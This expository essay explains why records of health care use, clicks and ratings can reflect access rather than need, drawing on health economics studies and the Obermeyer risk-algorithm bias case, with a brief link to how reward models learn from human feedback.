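# Inferring preferences from behavior that reflects access rather than need

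## Need, access and use, and how preferences are learned from behavior

Inferring preferences from behavior means working out what people want or need from what they do, such as what they buy, which doctor they visit, or which link they click. Economists have long worked this way, and software companies now do it on a very large scale, because behavior is easy to record and people often cannot say exactly what they want. A well-known weakness of the method is that what people do depends on what they are able to do, and a record of behavior rarely includes the options they lacked. For example, someone who lives two hours from the nearest clinic will make few visits to it, whether they are sick or well.

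Health economists have had particular reason to worry about mistaking use for need, because large budgets depend on the distinction. In 2014/15 the English National Health Service (NHS) passed £67 billion to local purchasing bodies under a formula meant to match money to need. Nobody can observe need directly, as Aragón Aragón, Chalkley and Goddard (2017) point out in *Defining and measuring unmet need to guide healthcare funding*, so the use of services often stands in for it. If some groups use less care than they need, a formula that relies on past use will send too little money to the areas where they live. Developers who train AI systems on choices, clicks and ratings face much the same problem, and the health economists' vocabulary fits their case fairly well.

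### Need, demand and access

Need is the care a person could benefit from, whether or not they seek or receive it. Demand is the care they would seek at the prices, distances and waits they face. Access is whether and how easily they can get care, given supply, price, distance, time and knowledge. Utilization, or use, is the recorded care they receive, such as visits, admissions or spending. Unmet need is need for which they have not received adequate care.

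Records of health care use leave out some need and include some care that nobody needed. *Need, demand, supply in health care* (Rodriguez Santana, Mason and colleagues, 2021) gives examples of both. In one, a woman is growing forgetful because she has dementia, but neither she nor her family knows she has it, so she needs care and doesn't demand it. In another, a patient with a cold presses the doctor for antibiotics and the doctor gives in, although antibiotics do nothing for a virus. This patient has demanded and used care without needing it.

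Demand for care can change while need stays the same. Rodriguez Santana and colleagues define demand as the level of use at which the health benefit people expect from a little more care equals the cost to them of getting it. That cost includes travel and waiting time, even where care is free. If the local clinic closes, demand falls, though people are as ill as before.

"Access" is the hardest of these terms to define. Levesque and colleagues (2013), in *Patient-centred access to health care*, treat it as the opportunity to complete a series of steps: recognizing a need, seeking care, reaching it, obtaining it and having the need met. People can drop out at any step, and most of those who drop out early leave no record. Rodriguez Santana and colleagues reserve the word for getting the right care, so a patient whose surgeon removes the wrong kidney has used health care without having access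 to the care they needed. That definition makes sense as a policy goal, but it makes it hard to study whether access drives use, because it includes use in the meaning of access. Culyer (2001), in *Equity*, suggests defining access as the expense and other burdens patients face in using services, which keeps it separate from use.

### Capacity to benefit

The definition of need as something a person could benefit from goes back to the economists Anthony Culyer and Adam Wagstaff, who call it "capacity to benefit". Under this definition, a patient with an untreatable disease needs better health but does not need care that would do nothing. When somebody invents a treatment, the need for health care rises even though nobody has become sicker. Culyer stresses comparing a patient's future health with and without care, rather than their health before and after it. A drug that only slows a decline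 therefore meets a need, even if the patient is worse at the end of the year than at the start.

*Accounting for Needs in Geographical Health Care Resource Allocation* (Barr, Kypridemos and colleagues, 2026) explains that capacity to benefit is a necessary condition for need but doesn't measure how much care someone needs. A patient who would benefit from a cheap course of tablets and one who would benefit from months in hospital both meet the condition. Culyer and Wagstaff therefore added a second step, which defines the amount of need as the spending it would take to exhaust a person's capacity to benefit, the point where more care brings no more health.

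Need in this sense can differ a good deal from capacity to benefit. Culyer imagines two equally ill patients, Charlie and Dawn, whose treatment would cost the same up to the point where neither could benefit further. Dawn would recover fully, while Charlie would improve only a little, so Dawn has the greater capacity to benefit even though their needs are equal. Culyer and Wagstaff (1992), in *Need, equity and equality in health and health care*, therefore treat distributing care in proportion to need and distributing it in proportion to capacity to benefit as separate principles, and criticize both.

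Barr and colleagues regard providing care until a person can benefit no further as a "Rolls Royce" standard that only some people could ever enjoy. They instead use the cost of giving a health system's standard package of care to everyone who could benefit from it. This is more practical, but they acknowledge that the package is often undefined and that policymakers assume the standard is whatever the system delivers on average. Use then becomes, once again, the measure of how much care a need requires.

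### The inverse care law and a model with two districts

In 1971 Julian Tudor Hart, a general practitioner from a Welsh mining village, gave the best-known statement of how access and need relate. He wrote in *The inverse care law* (Tudor Hart, 1971) that good medical care "tends to vary inversely with the need for it in the ...", and that this pattern is stronger where market forces have more influence over medicine. Doctors, researchers and politicians were still quoting him more than 45 years later, according to his *BMJ* obituary (Warren, 2018). *Tackling the inverse care law* (Health Foundation, 2022) found that general practices in deprived areas of England had relatively less money and fewer doctors than those in wealthy areas.

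"Law" is a generous word for a tendency, and Tudor Hart's sentence concerns the care on offer, which is not quite the care that people use. How closely use follows supply is a matter for measurement, and the answer varies by country and type of care. But if he was even roughly right, the consequences for inference are bad, as a very simple model makes clear:

recorded use = need × access

Here need is the number of people who could benefit from care, and access is the share of them who get it. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 ill people, and 80% of them see a doctor in the first district but only 40% in the second, so the records show 800 patients in the first and 400 in the second. An analyst who reads the records as a measure of need will conclude that the first district has twice as much need, and a program that learns from the same records will make the same mistake. If a ministry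 divides its budget on that basis, the first district gets two thirds of the money when half would be fair, and it can spend the surplus on making its doctors even easier to reach.

Collecting more records of the same kind does not help. A count of 800 could come from 1,000 ill people with 80% access, 2,000 with 40% access, or 800 with perfect access. Statisticians call this a failure of identification, meaning that the data and assumptions together do not determine a single answer, however much data there is. Choosing between these possibilities requires information about need or access from outside the records.

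The difference in access distorts the comparison. If 60% of the ill had seen a doctor in both districts, the records would show 600 patients in each, which understates need but correctly shows it as equal. Aragón Aragón and colleagues make a similar point about budgets, where the central question is how unmet need is distributed across the country, not only whether it exists. The inverse care law describes the most damaging distribution. If the second district had 1,500 ill people and access stayed at 40%, its records would show 600 patients against the first district's 800, so the sicker district would look healthier.

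The model is crude because it ignores care that patients receive but don't need, such as antibiotics for a cold, and applies the same rate of access to everyone who is ill. The first omission can hide a lot of unmet need. Barr, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Accounting for unmet need in equitable healthcare resource allocation* that excess care for some people can cancel out missing care for others in a district's total. Spending then looks about right even though many patients go without care.

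### Why someone may be missing from the records

A person may be absent from treatment records because she does not need the care, because she needs it but does not want it, or because she wants it but cannot get it. The second group includes patients near the end of life who turn down an unpleasant treatment that would add a few months. Rodriguez Santana and colleagues describe someone in the third group, a depressed woman whose doctor has referred her for psychotherapy but who must wait six months for it. During those months, the treatment records do not distinguish her from people who do not need the care or do not want it.

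The three cases support very different conclusions about preferences. The patient who refuses treatment has revealed a preference, and the healthy person has revealed very little. The woman on the waiting list wants the treatment that the record suggests she is going without.

The forgetful woman with undiagnosed dementia is harder to place. Rodriguez Santana and colleagues, drawing on an earlier Canadian classification, group unperceived need with need that people choose to leave unmet, because neither produces demand. That is reasonable for a planner counting demand, but it would mislead anyone inferring preferences, since only the patient who refuses care has made a decision. If access includes knowledge, the woman with dementia belongs with the people who cannot get care.

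When people do not want a service, the reason may be how it is provided. Economists usually separate supply-side causes of unmet need, where services are lacking, from demand-side causes, where services exist but people do not use them. Barr, Anselmi and colleagues note that many demand-side causes trace back to problems on the supply side, such as poor quality or care that patients find unacceptable. A patient who has stopped going to a bad clinic might well want care from a good one.

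### Learning from choices and clicks

Economists use the term "revealed preference" for inferring what people prefer from what they choose. If a shopper buys apples when pears were on the next shelf at the same price, the shopper presumably prefers apples. If the shop had sold out of pears, the purchase would be no evidence of that preference. The choice set is the set of options that a person knew of and could actually have chosen, and the inference is only as reliable as the analyst's knowledge of that set.

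Developers use a close relative of this method to train chatbots. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so they show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. From many such judgments they train a reward model, a program that gives any answer a numerical score. In the usual version, if answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the model's probability that a person prefers A is

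P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Developers train the reward model so that these probabilities match the recorded judgments as closely as possible. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. If the reward model overrates some kinds of answers, this training pushes the chatbot toward them.

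Asking people for judgments is slow and expensive. Developers can also use implicit feedback, which is behavior that software logs during normal use, such as a click, a copied paragraph, a skipped song, or a request for a second attempt. Implicit feedback is far more plentiful, and it comes from real users pursuing their own purposes. But it depends on exposure (whether a user saw the item at all) as well as interest, just as use in the two districts depended on access as well as need, so an item that few people see gets few clicks, however good it is.

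### Bradshaw's four kinds of need

Clicks and ratings measure different things, and a taxonomy from British social policy helps distinguish them. *A taxonomy of social need* (Bradshaw, 1972) describes four definitions of need that administrators and researchers were using, often without saying which. Its example is a council that wants to know how many old people need public housing. The council can count those whose homes are overcrowded or lack basic amenities (normative need). It can ask people whether they would like to move (felt need), or count the names on its waiting list (expressed need). It can also identify what its current elderly tenants have in common and look for others like them (comparative need).

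Bradshaw had no software in mind. The two right-hand columns below extend his scheme to the data that AI developers collect.

| Kind of need | Bradshaw's definition | Nearest data in AI training | Weakness in both settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normative | An expert sets a standard and some people fall short of it | Rubrics that experts write for grading answers | Experts disagree, and their values may differ from those of the people they judge |
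| Felt | People say what they want when someone asks | Ratings and other stated preferences | People seldom ask for what they do not know exists |
| Expressed | People turn a want into a request | Clicks, copies and other logged actions | People who meet obstacles leave no trace |
| Comparative | People resemble those who get a service, and go without it | Comparisons between similar groups of users | Present provision becomes the standard, even if it is poor |

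The match is loosest for ratings. Felt need is a person's own sense of what they need, but the people who compare chatbot answers are often paid raters judging replies to someone else's question. Their judgments are then closer to normative need, especially when they follow a rubric.

Clicks are a better match, and Bradshaw's complaints about waiting lists apply to them almost unchanged. He considered the list the easiest measure to obtain and the most inadequate. It includes people who have found a home but never withdrew their names, and it omits anyone the council's rules bar from applying. A click log likewise includes clicks that people regret and omits people who gave up before they reached the page.

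Bradshaw also looked at combinations of the four definitions of need. One group is in need by the expert's standard, feels the need and resembles people who already get the service, but has never asked for it. He put this down to stigma, distance, charges, off-putting procedures or not knowing that the service exists. He called these people "the iceberg below the waterline" and suggested that a council short of houses might decide to house them first. A reward model that learns only from logged requests and clicks has no data about users in the same position.

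## How far health care use follows supply rather than need

In the two imaginary districts, a twofold gap in access was enough to make the records misleading. Real gaps may be smaller, and if access varies much less than illness does, records of use are a tolerable guide to need. Economists have tested this by surveying rich and poor people, following patients who move, and randomly assigning people better or worse insurance. Their results differ, partly because countries differ and partly because each method detects only some kinds of barrier.

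### Rich and poor people with equal need

Poor people in wealthy countries tend to use more health care than rich people, but they are also sicker, so their higher use doesn't necessarily contradict the inverse care law. In the Netherlands in the 1980s, well-off people with private insurance saw general practitioners less often than poorer people with public insurance. As van Doorslaer and Wagstaff point out in *Equity in the delivery of health care* (1992), this difference doesn't show whether care was distributed fairly, because the privately insured were also healthier.

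It is useful to compare people who have the same need but different incomes. A system provides equal treatment for equal need, which economists call horizontal equity, if healthy people receive care worth the same amount each year whatever their income, and if illness raises that amount equally for people on low and high incomes. Van Doorslaer and Wagstaff tested for horizontal equity in seven European countries and the United States, and most of the eight failed the test. The failures were not clearly linked to any type of health system.

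Comparing countries requires a single number, and the usual one starts from the concentration index. Bago d'Uva, Jones and van Doorslaer (2007), in *Measurement of Horizontal Inequity in Health Care Utilisation using European Panel Data*, give it as

CI = 2 × cov(y, R) / mean(y)

where y is a person's number of doctor visits, R is their rank in the income distribution, from 0 for the poorest to 1 for the richest, and cov is the covariance, which is positive when visits rise with rank. A positive index therefore means that the rich use more care, and a negative one that the poor do. To allow for need, analysts fit a regression of visits on age, sex and reported health, along with income, education and similar factors. They use it to predict how many visits each person would make if only need varied. The horizontal inequity index is the difference between two concentration indices:

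HI = CI(actual use) − CI(use predicted from need)

Some invented figures for five income groups show why the subtraction matters.

| Income group | Actual visits per person | Visits predicted from need |
|---|---|---|
| Poorest fifth | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Second fifth | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Middle fifth | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Fourth fifth | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Richest fifth | 4.0 | 3.0 |

The concentration index is −0.08 for actual visits and −0.16 for predicted visits, so the horizontal inequity index is +0.08. Relative to need, care in this country favors the rich, even though the poorest fifth sees doctors 50% more often than the richest fifth.

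Van Doorslaer later led a comparison of 21 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy nations, using surveys from around 2000. After adjusting for need, the study found that doctor visits overall favored the better-off in about half of the countries. Most countries showed little inequity in visits to general practitioners, and any inequity often favored the poor. Specialist visits favored the better-off in every country with data. An OECD update, using surveys from 2008–09 in 19 countries, found broadly the same pattern.

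The split makes sense because general practitioners are usually nearby and cheap or free to see. Specialists are scarcer, and in several countries private insurance lets people skip the public queue. Van Doorslaer and Wagstaff also list smaller obstacles for people on low incomes, such as longer journeys by public transport and, in the 1980s, having no home telephone to make appointments. Even a uniform fee deters poor patients more than rich ones.

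These results depend on how well need is predicted, and the predictions are weak. Regression models typically explain only a small part of the variation in doctor visits between individuals. If the unexplained part rises with income, the conventional index counts it all as inequity, although some of it may be need that the survey didn't measure. Bago d'Uva and colleagues propose a more conservative index that counts only variation they can link to factors other than need, such as income or education.

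They also improved the measure of need by using a survey that followed the same Europeans for up to eight years, from 1994 to 2001. Repeated observations let them sort people into types with persistently high or low use, estimate how far health and age predicted a person's type, and count the predicted part as need. The estimate of inequity rose in most countries. They conclude that better control for need often shows use favoring the rich more strongly, which suggests that simpler studies have understated the inequity.

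Even if surveys recorded health perfectly, the regression would still hide inequity, because it takes the average amount of care sick people get as the amount they need. *Measurement of Inequity in Health Care with Heterogeneous Response* (Van de Poel, Van Doorslaer and O'Donnell, 2011) traces this to a norm that earlier researchers had stated openly, that "on average, the system gets it right". Suppose an illness calls for eight extra visits, and rich patients make all eight while poor patients make four. If three quarters of the patients are poor, the average is five. An analyst who takes five as the need will conclude that poor patients are one visit short, when they are actually four short.

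Van de Poel and colleagues instead predict everyone's need from how health care use responds to illness in the group whose care comes closest to matching need. They expected this to reveal more inequity in favor of the rich, and it did in all four countries they studied (Bangladesh, India, Malaysia and the Philippines). They think the usual norm may be reasonable in developed countries with near-universal coverage, but it is much harder to defend where most people who need care go without it.

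Even a perfect horizontal inequity index would miss some barriers, because it measures only differences related to income. If a region has half the doctors it needs, and its rich and poor residents go without care equally often, the index for that region is zero. Finding this kind of barrier requires comparing places.

### Patients who move

In 2010 Medicare, the US public insurance program for people over 65, spent an average of $14,423 per enrollee in Miami and $7,819 in Minneapolis, after adjustment for age, sex and race. People in Miami may be sicker, or their doctors may do more. In *Sources of Geographic Variation in Health Care*, Finkelstein, Gentzkow and Williams (2016) separated these explanations by following patients who moved.

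When a woman moves from Miami to Minneapolis, the change in her use of care shows how much of Miami's high spending comes from its doctors and how much from its patients. If it all comes from doctors, her use should fall to the Minneapolis level as soon as she arrives. If it all comes from patients, her use should stay the same, because she brings her illnesses and her attitude to doctors with her. A partial fall would mean that both contribute.

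Finkelstein and colleagues had records for 2.5 million patients from 1998 to 2008, of whom about half a million had moved once between the country's 306 hospital regions. They first removed regional differences in prices, so that spending measured the quantity of care. They then modeled each patient's use in each year as

log(use) = patient effect + place effect + adjustments for age, year and the move itself

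This is close to the formula for the two districts, since taking logarithms turns need × access into a sum. When a patient moves, her patient effect stays the same while her place effect changes, so the change in her use provides the outside information that the districts' records lacked.

Moving can itself affect how much care people use, for instance because people often move after a bereavement. The researchers removed this effect by comparing moves in different directions. Suppose use rises by 30% among people who move from region A to region B and falls by 10% among those who move from B to A. Moving itself then adds roughly 10%, and the difference between the two regions is roughly 20%.

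When patients moved, their health care use immediately changed by about half of the gap between the old and new regions' averages, then stayed flat for up to nine years. In the full model, patients account for 47% of the gap between high-use and low-use regions, and place accounts for 53%. Patients account for only 30% of the gap between Miami and Minneapolis. The estimated place effects imply that the same person would receive about 50% more care in the top tenth of regions than in the bottom tenth.

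The nearly even split depends somewhat on the use of logarithms, which give more weight to differences among people who use little care. Place looked considerably more important when the researchers converted their results into dollars. They estimated that making patients alike everywhere would shrink regional differences by 27%, while making places alike would shrink them by 72%.

The method would overstate the effect of place if people who suddenly fell ill tended to move to high-use regions. This is a reasonable worry, since 13% of older Americans who move between regions give health problems or health services as the main reason. But spending on a sudden illness should peak and then fade, and the researchers found no such peak after moves. They also looked for signs of habit, such as patients from high-use regions continuing to demand tests. Use changed as much after moves to lower-use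 regions as after moves to higher-use ones, and it did not drift gradually afterward, so habit probably plays a small part over these years. The data cannot rule out habits that patients formed much earlier in life.

The patient share is 71% for whether someone visits an emergency room and 61% for preventive care, but only 24% for inpatient care, 14% for imaging and 9% for diagnostic tests. Patients mostly decide whether to go to an emergency room, while doctors decide which tests to order. *Geographic Variation in Healthcare Utilization*, which also follows physicians who move, attributes at least a third of US regional differences to how intensively local physicians treat similar patients. A large place effect can therefore mean that doctors in one region provide too much care or that patients elsewhere cannot get enough.

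### The same test in other countries

Medicare patients might be a special case, but researchers have repeated the test elsewhere, including in England and Norway. In Norway, hospital doctors are on fixed salaries, all hospitals face the same financial incentives, and patients pay little. Godøy and Huitfeldt (2018), in *Regional variation in healthcare utilization and mortality*, studied 2.9 million Norwegians aged 30 to 75, about 116,000 of whom had moved between 28 hospital regions. Place explained about half of the regional variation in hospital use, much as in the United States. Regional variation therefore seems to persist even without the financial incentives that many people blame for it in the United States.

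The effect of place varies with education. In the published version, *Regional variation in health care utilization and mortality* (2020), place accounts for 75% of the regional gap among people who did not finish high school and 40% among those who did. Its effect is negligible among people with a college degree. One possible explanation is that educated patients know how to get the care they want wherever they live, while others take what the local system offers. If so, health care use is a much better guide to demand for more educated people than for less educated people.

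Place matters less in the Netherlands, where everyone must buy a standard insurance package. *Causes of regional variation in Dutch healthcare expenditures* (Moura, Salm and colleagues, 2019) used records for the whole population from 2006 to 2013, including about 550,000 people who had moved between provinces. It attributes 27% of the variation in spending to place and 73% to patients. Bringing every province's place effect to the level of the lowest quarter would save only 2.8% of spending, or about €50 per person a year.

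The Dutch study also shows that the patient share depends heavily on which regions a researcher compares. Patients explained 87% of the difference when Moura and colleagues compared provinces with many old people to provinces with few, but only 18% when they compared provinces with high estimated place effects to provinces with low ones. Both figures are valid, but no single percentage describes a whole country, because two provinces can have similar doctors and very different patients, or the reverse.

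Patients also differ between regions partly because of who moves where within a country. Salm, who worked on the Dutch study, found that this sorting accounts for about 28% of the regional variation in Dutch health costs. Between 1998 and 2018 it raised average costs in outlying provinces by up to 3%, and the Dutch system for compensating insurers made up only part of the difference.

In Germany, place matters less still. Salm and Wübker (2020), in *Sources of regional variation in healthcare utilization in Germany*, found that patients' characteristics overwhelmingly explain regional variation in outpatient care, and they suggest that German rules limit differences in supply. In Hungary, by contrast, place accounts for 68% of the variation in outpatient spending but almost none of the variation in inpatient spending, according to *Geographic and Socioeconomic Variation in Healthcare*. Place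 explains about four fifths of the outpatient variation among working-age people without jobs but less than two fifths among people with above-median wages, a pattern similar to the Norwegian result for education.

| Country and type of care | Share due to patients | Share due to place | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, all care for Medicare patients over 65 | 47% | 53% | Finkelstein and colleagues |
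| Norway, hospital care | About 50% | About 50% | Godøy and Huitfeldt |
| Netherlands, standard insured care | 73% | 27% | Moura and colleagues |
| Germany, outpatient care | 80–90% | 10–20% | Salm and Wübker, as cited by Moura and colleagues |
| Hungary, outpatient care | 32% | 68% | *Geographic and Socioeconomic Variation in Healthcare* |
| Hungary, prescription drugs | 65% | 35% | *Geographic and Socioeconomic Variation in Healthcare* |
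| Hungary, inpatient care | Nearly all | Almost none | *Geographic and Socioeconomic Variation in Healthcare* |

The rows are only roughly comparable. The American figures cover older people and exclude price differences, while the Dutch figures cover all ages and include regional price differences in the effect of place. The studies also use regions of very different sizes.

Low use in a region with little supply may or may not harm anyone. In Norway, regions with higher place effects did not have significantly lower overall mortality, though they did have fewer deaths from cancer. But in Australia, regions had more suicides where Medicare, the public insurance program, spent less on mental health services outside hospitals. Australian researchers report this in The Medical Republic's *Just $7 extra per person could prevent 300 suicides a year*. They link the variation in spending mostly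 to factors such as shortages of doctors and mental health staff, rather than to differences in how many people were unwell.

### Experiments with insurance

Movers choose where to go, so studies of them leave some doubt that no statistical adjustment can remove. An experiment can do better by changing access at random. The groups then start with the same need on average, so any later difference in use must come from access. The United States has run two large experiments of this kind, but both changed the price patients paid for care, not the supply of doctors.

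Between 1974 and 1982 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, randomly assigned families in six parts of the United States, about 5,800 people in all, to different insurance plans. Some families received free care. Others paid 25%, 50% or 95% of their bills, up to an annual limit that depended on their income. Care for people on the free plan cost about 45% more in total than care for people on the 95% plan, mostly because they sought care more often. Once a patient had started treatment, the plan had little effect on what the treatment cost.

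Cost sharing reduced effective care about as much as care of little value. Economists had hoped it would discourage mainly unnecessary care, but patients were poor at telling which care they needed. Doctors who reviewed hospital records from the experiment judged a little under a quarter of admissions inappropriate, both among patients who had to pay and among those who did not. For the average person, the extra care under the free plan made no measurable difference to health. Free care did benefit poor people with high blood pressure, by lowering their blood pressure.

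The income-related limit makes the effects of charges in the RAND results look milder than they would be under an ordinary insurance plan. Van Doorslaer and Wagstaff quote an interim report in which the experimenters found that poor families responded to charges no more strongly than other families, but only because the experiment charged them less. The experimenters expected that charges unrelated to income would affect poorer families differently.

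In 2008 Oregon had room for about 10,000 more adults in Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. About 90,000 people signed up, so the state drew names by lottery. Many winners didn't complete their applications or didn't qualify, so researchers compared all winners with all losers and scaled up the difference to account for the winners who stayed uninsured. In roughly the first year, Medicaid raised outpatient visits by about 35% and the chance of a hospital admission by about 30%. It also raised emergency room visits by about 40% over 18 months, including visits for problems that a family doctor could have treated.

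After about two years, people who got Medicaid through the lottery had considerably less depression and less financial strain. The researchers found no significant improvement in blood pressure, cholesterol or blood sugar, though their estimates were too imprecise to exclude a useful benefit. Medicaid also raised the share of people newly diagnosed with diabetes by nearly four percentage points, from a base of about 1%. Doctors were finding diabetes that people already had, so these people's medical records from before they had insurance would have made them look healthier than they were.

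Both experiments show that use can change by a third or more while need stays the same. They don't show that the lower level of use was always too low. If need means capacity to benefit, much of the care people gave up under RAND's charges apparently would not have met a need, though some would have.

### How well the premise holds

The claim that use follows access more than need is too strong as a general statement, and migration studies can make it look better supported than it is. These studies break down the differences between regional averages, which are small compared with the differences between people. Average use across US hospital regions has a standard deviation of $779 a year, while the standard deviation across individual patients is about $10,000. Squaring the ratio suggests that regional differences make up less than 1% of the variation between individuals. Even if half of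 geographic variation is due to place, that half is a very small share of the total variation in use. Knowing whether a particular American had a heart attack this year helps predict her use of care far more than knowing where she lives.

The effect of place on health care use matters more for a ministry setting budgets than for a doctor looking at one patient's record. Heart attacks and other chance events average out over 100,000 people, but the effect of living in a region with few doctors does not. So the larger the groups an analyst compares, the more place matters relative to chance. The same applies to a program that learns average patterns from millions of records.

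The 1% figure also leaves out barriers within regions. Someone with no car, poor English or little money may live next to a well-staffed clinic and still go without care. These barriers stay with people who move, so a migration study counts them as part of the patient effect. Medicare patients have fairly uniform insurance, which removes one of the biggest differences in access among younger Americans. Van Doorslaer and Wagstaff cite figures showing that 37 million Americans had no insurance in 1986.

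The patient share combines health and preferences, so it is not a measure of need. Finkelstein and colleagues call it "demand" and include in it how patients weigh the unpleasantness of treatment against its benefits and what they believe about prolonging life. Two equally ill people with different attitudes to surgery have different patient effects. When the researchers tried to isolate health, they found it could explain 22% to 37% of the gap between high-use and low-use regions, depending on the measure. The rest of the 47% patient share may reflect preferences or illness that their data missed.

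Even those figures required a correction, because the standard measures of health come from diagnoses in insurance claims. Doctors who order more tests find and record more illness, so patients in high-use regions look sicker than they are. Finkelstein and colleagues used the movers again to estimate this effect and concluded that about half of the regional variation in recorded health comes from the place rather than the patients. Without the correction, health would have appeared to explain between 40% and 80% of the gap in use. A researcher who simply controlled for recorded illness would have been far too confident that use follows need.

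Place effects are not a pure measure of access either. They reflect doctors' habits and beliefs as well as the number of clinics, and may also reflect the local climate or air pollution. They do not always follow the inverse care law. In the American data, they are higher where patients are sicker, perhaps because hospitals and specialists eventually go where there is work for them. When supply responds to need in this way, use is a better guide to which regions need more care, but it exaggerates the differences between them, because sicker regions have both more illness and more treatment for each illness.

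Need still has a strong influence on use. Age and reported health are usually the best predictors of who sees a doctor, and differences between patients explain a substantial part of the regional variation in use in every country studied. Supply also matters nearly everywhere, and it outweighs all patient characteristics combined in some settings, such as American diagnostic tests, Hungarian outpatient care and hospital care for Norwegians who left school early. It explains very little of the regional variation in German outpatient care and Hungarian inpatient care. Use often depends most on where people live among those with the least education or no job. These people are also more likely to be ill, so records of use are least reliable for a group with greater need.

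## An algorithm that learned spending instead of illness

Records of health care use understate the needs of people who have trouble getting care, so a program that learns from those records is likely to understate them too. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found this fault in a commercial product that helped American health systems decide which patients should get extra help. Outside researchers can rarely examine such products closely, but this team had the program's inputs, scores and the quantity it predicted, along with the medical records of the patients it scored.

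### What the program was for

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programs for patients with complicated illnesses. The programs provide a dedicated team of nurses and extra primary care appointments, meant to catch problems before they become emergencies. This help is expensive, so health systems use software to choose who gets it. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people in the United States each year.

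Ideally, the software would find the patients who would benefit most from the extra help, which is close to what Culyer and Wagstaff mean by capacity to benefit. This benefit is hard to estimate because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the help. Health systems instead assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and the software's developers used future spending as a proxy for need. The program uses a patient's insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, to predict the patient's total medical costs in the next. Spending was therefore the model's label, the quantity it learned to predict. The inputs did not include race.

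Cost was a reasonable choice in some ways. The programs exist partly to save money, and sicker patients cost more on average. Obermeyer also points out, in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that cost data are widely available and need no cleaning. The Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of the ten most widely used products by how well they predicted cost.

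The researchers studied primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Of these, 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white. All had insurance, about 71% commercially and the rest through Medicare. The health system automatically identified patients who scored in the top 3% for enrollment. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether the program would help them.

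### Equal scores and unequal health

To compare the scores with illness rather than spending, the researchers used electronic medical records. They counted each patient's active chronic conditions and looked at blood pressure readings and laboratory results that show how severe the most common conditions were.

At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, while white patients with the same score had 3.8. Black patients at any given score also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia, and higher cholesterol. The gaps in blood pressure and blood sugar imply differences in death rates of 7.6% and 30%, respectively.

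The researchers then simulated a selection without this gap. They compared the white patient just above the cutoff with the Black patient just below it, and if the white patient had fewer chronic conditions, they swapped the two. They repeated this until the patients on either side of the cutoff were equally sick. The swaps raised the Black share of those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase measures how unequal the original selection was. A real program might not reach 46.5%, because the simulation relied on illness counts that nobody has when the algorithm assigns scores.

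Black patients had 58% more active chronic conditions than white patients, but their average costs were only 12% higher, at $8,442 a year compared with $7,540. As in the invented figures for five income groups, the sicker group used more care, but not enough more to match its need. A share of 17.7% could still easily have looked fair, since Black patients made up only 12% of the sample and had higher average costs.

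### Why the usual check missed it

A standard test for bias is calibration, or whether a score means the same thing for different groups. If this program predicts the same cost for two groups of patients, their actual costs should be about the same, and they were. Among patients with the median score, Black patients later had costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

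It passed because it predicted spending well, and spending per illness differed between the groups. Suppose each chronic condition leads to $10,000 of spending for a white patient and $8,000 for a Black patient. A white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five will each cost $40,000, so a perfect predictor of cost will give them the same score. More accurate predictions cannot remove this bias, because even perfect predictions have it.

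Black patients' actual costs were $1,801 a year lower than those of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, or $1,144 lower when the specific conditions were the same. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poor patients can struggle to reach a doctor even when insured, because of distance, transportation, work or child care, and that discrimination and distrust may also reduce their use of care. In one trial they cite, Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when randomly assigned to a Black doctor.

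A gap in spending does not show which group was getting the right amount of care. White patients may have received some care they didn't need. But Black patients had more severe high blood pressure and diabetes than white patients with the same score, which suggests they were missing some useful care. Either way, the ranking put white patients ahead of sicker Black patients.

Doctors made the final decision on many enrollments, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores, at the same enrollment rates, would have made that share 18.3%, while choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised it to 26.9%.

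### Retraining the model on other labels

The researchers next trained three models of their own on the hospital's data, in the same way and again without race. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of active chronic conditions. They trained the models on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

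| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model predicted its own label best and the others fairly well, so any of the three would have been defensible by ordinary standards of prediction. But the model that predicted illness put nearly twice as many Black patients in the top group as the model that predicted total cost. The model that predicted avoidable cost fell in between, probably because Black patients' costs included more emergency care.

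These percentages do not measure how much of the gap in illness remained under each label. A closer measure comes from the program's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients after the researchers contacted it. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost, keeping the inputs and training process the same. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

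Even the illness label counts a chronic condition only if a doctor has diagnosed it. The records of the Medicare patients who moved had the same flaw. If Black patients in the hospital's data saw doctors less often than equally sick white patients, the records probably omitted more of their illness, and the true gap was wider than the study found. Laboratory results avoid some of this problem, but only for patients who have been tested.

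### Label bias

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) defines label bias as systematic error in the recorded version of an outcome that nobody observes directly. Police records are another example. An arrest depends on where the police patrol as well as on what a person did, so a model that predicts arrests is different from one that predicts crime, though the two may look alike.

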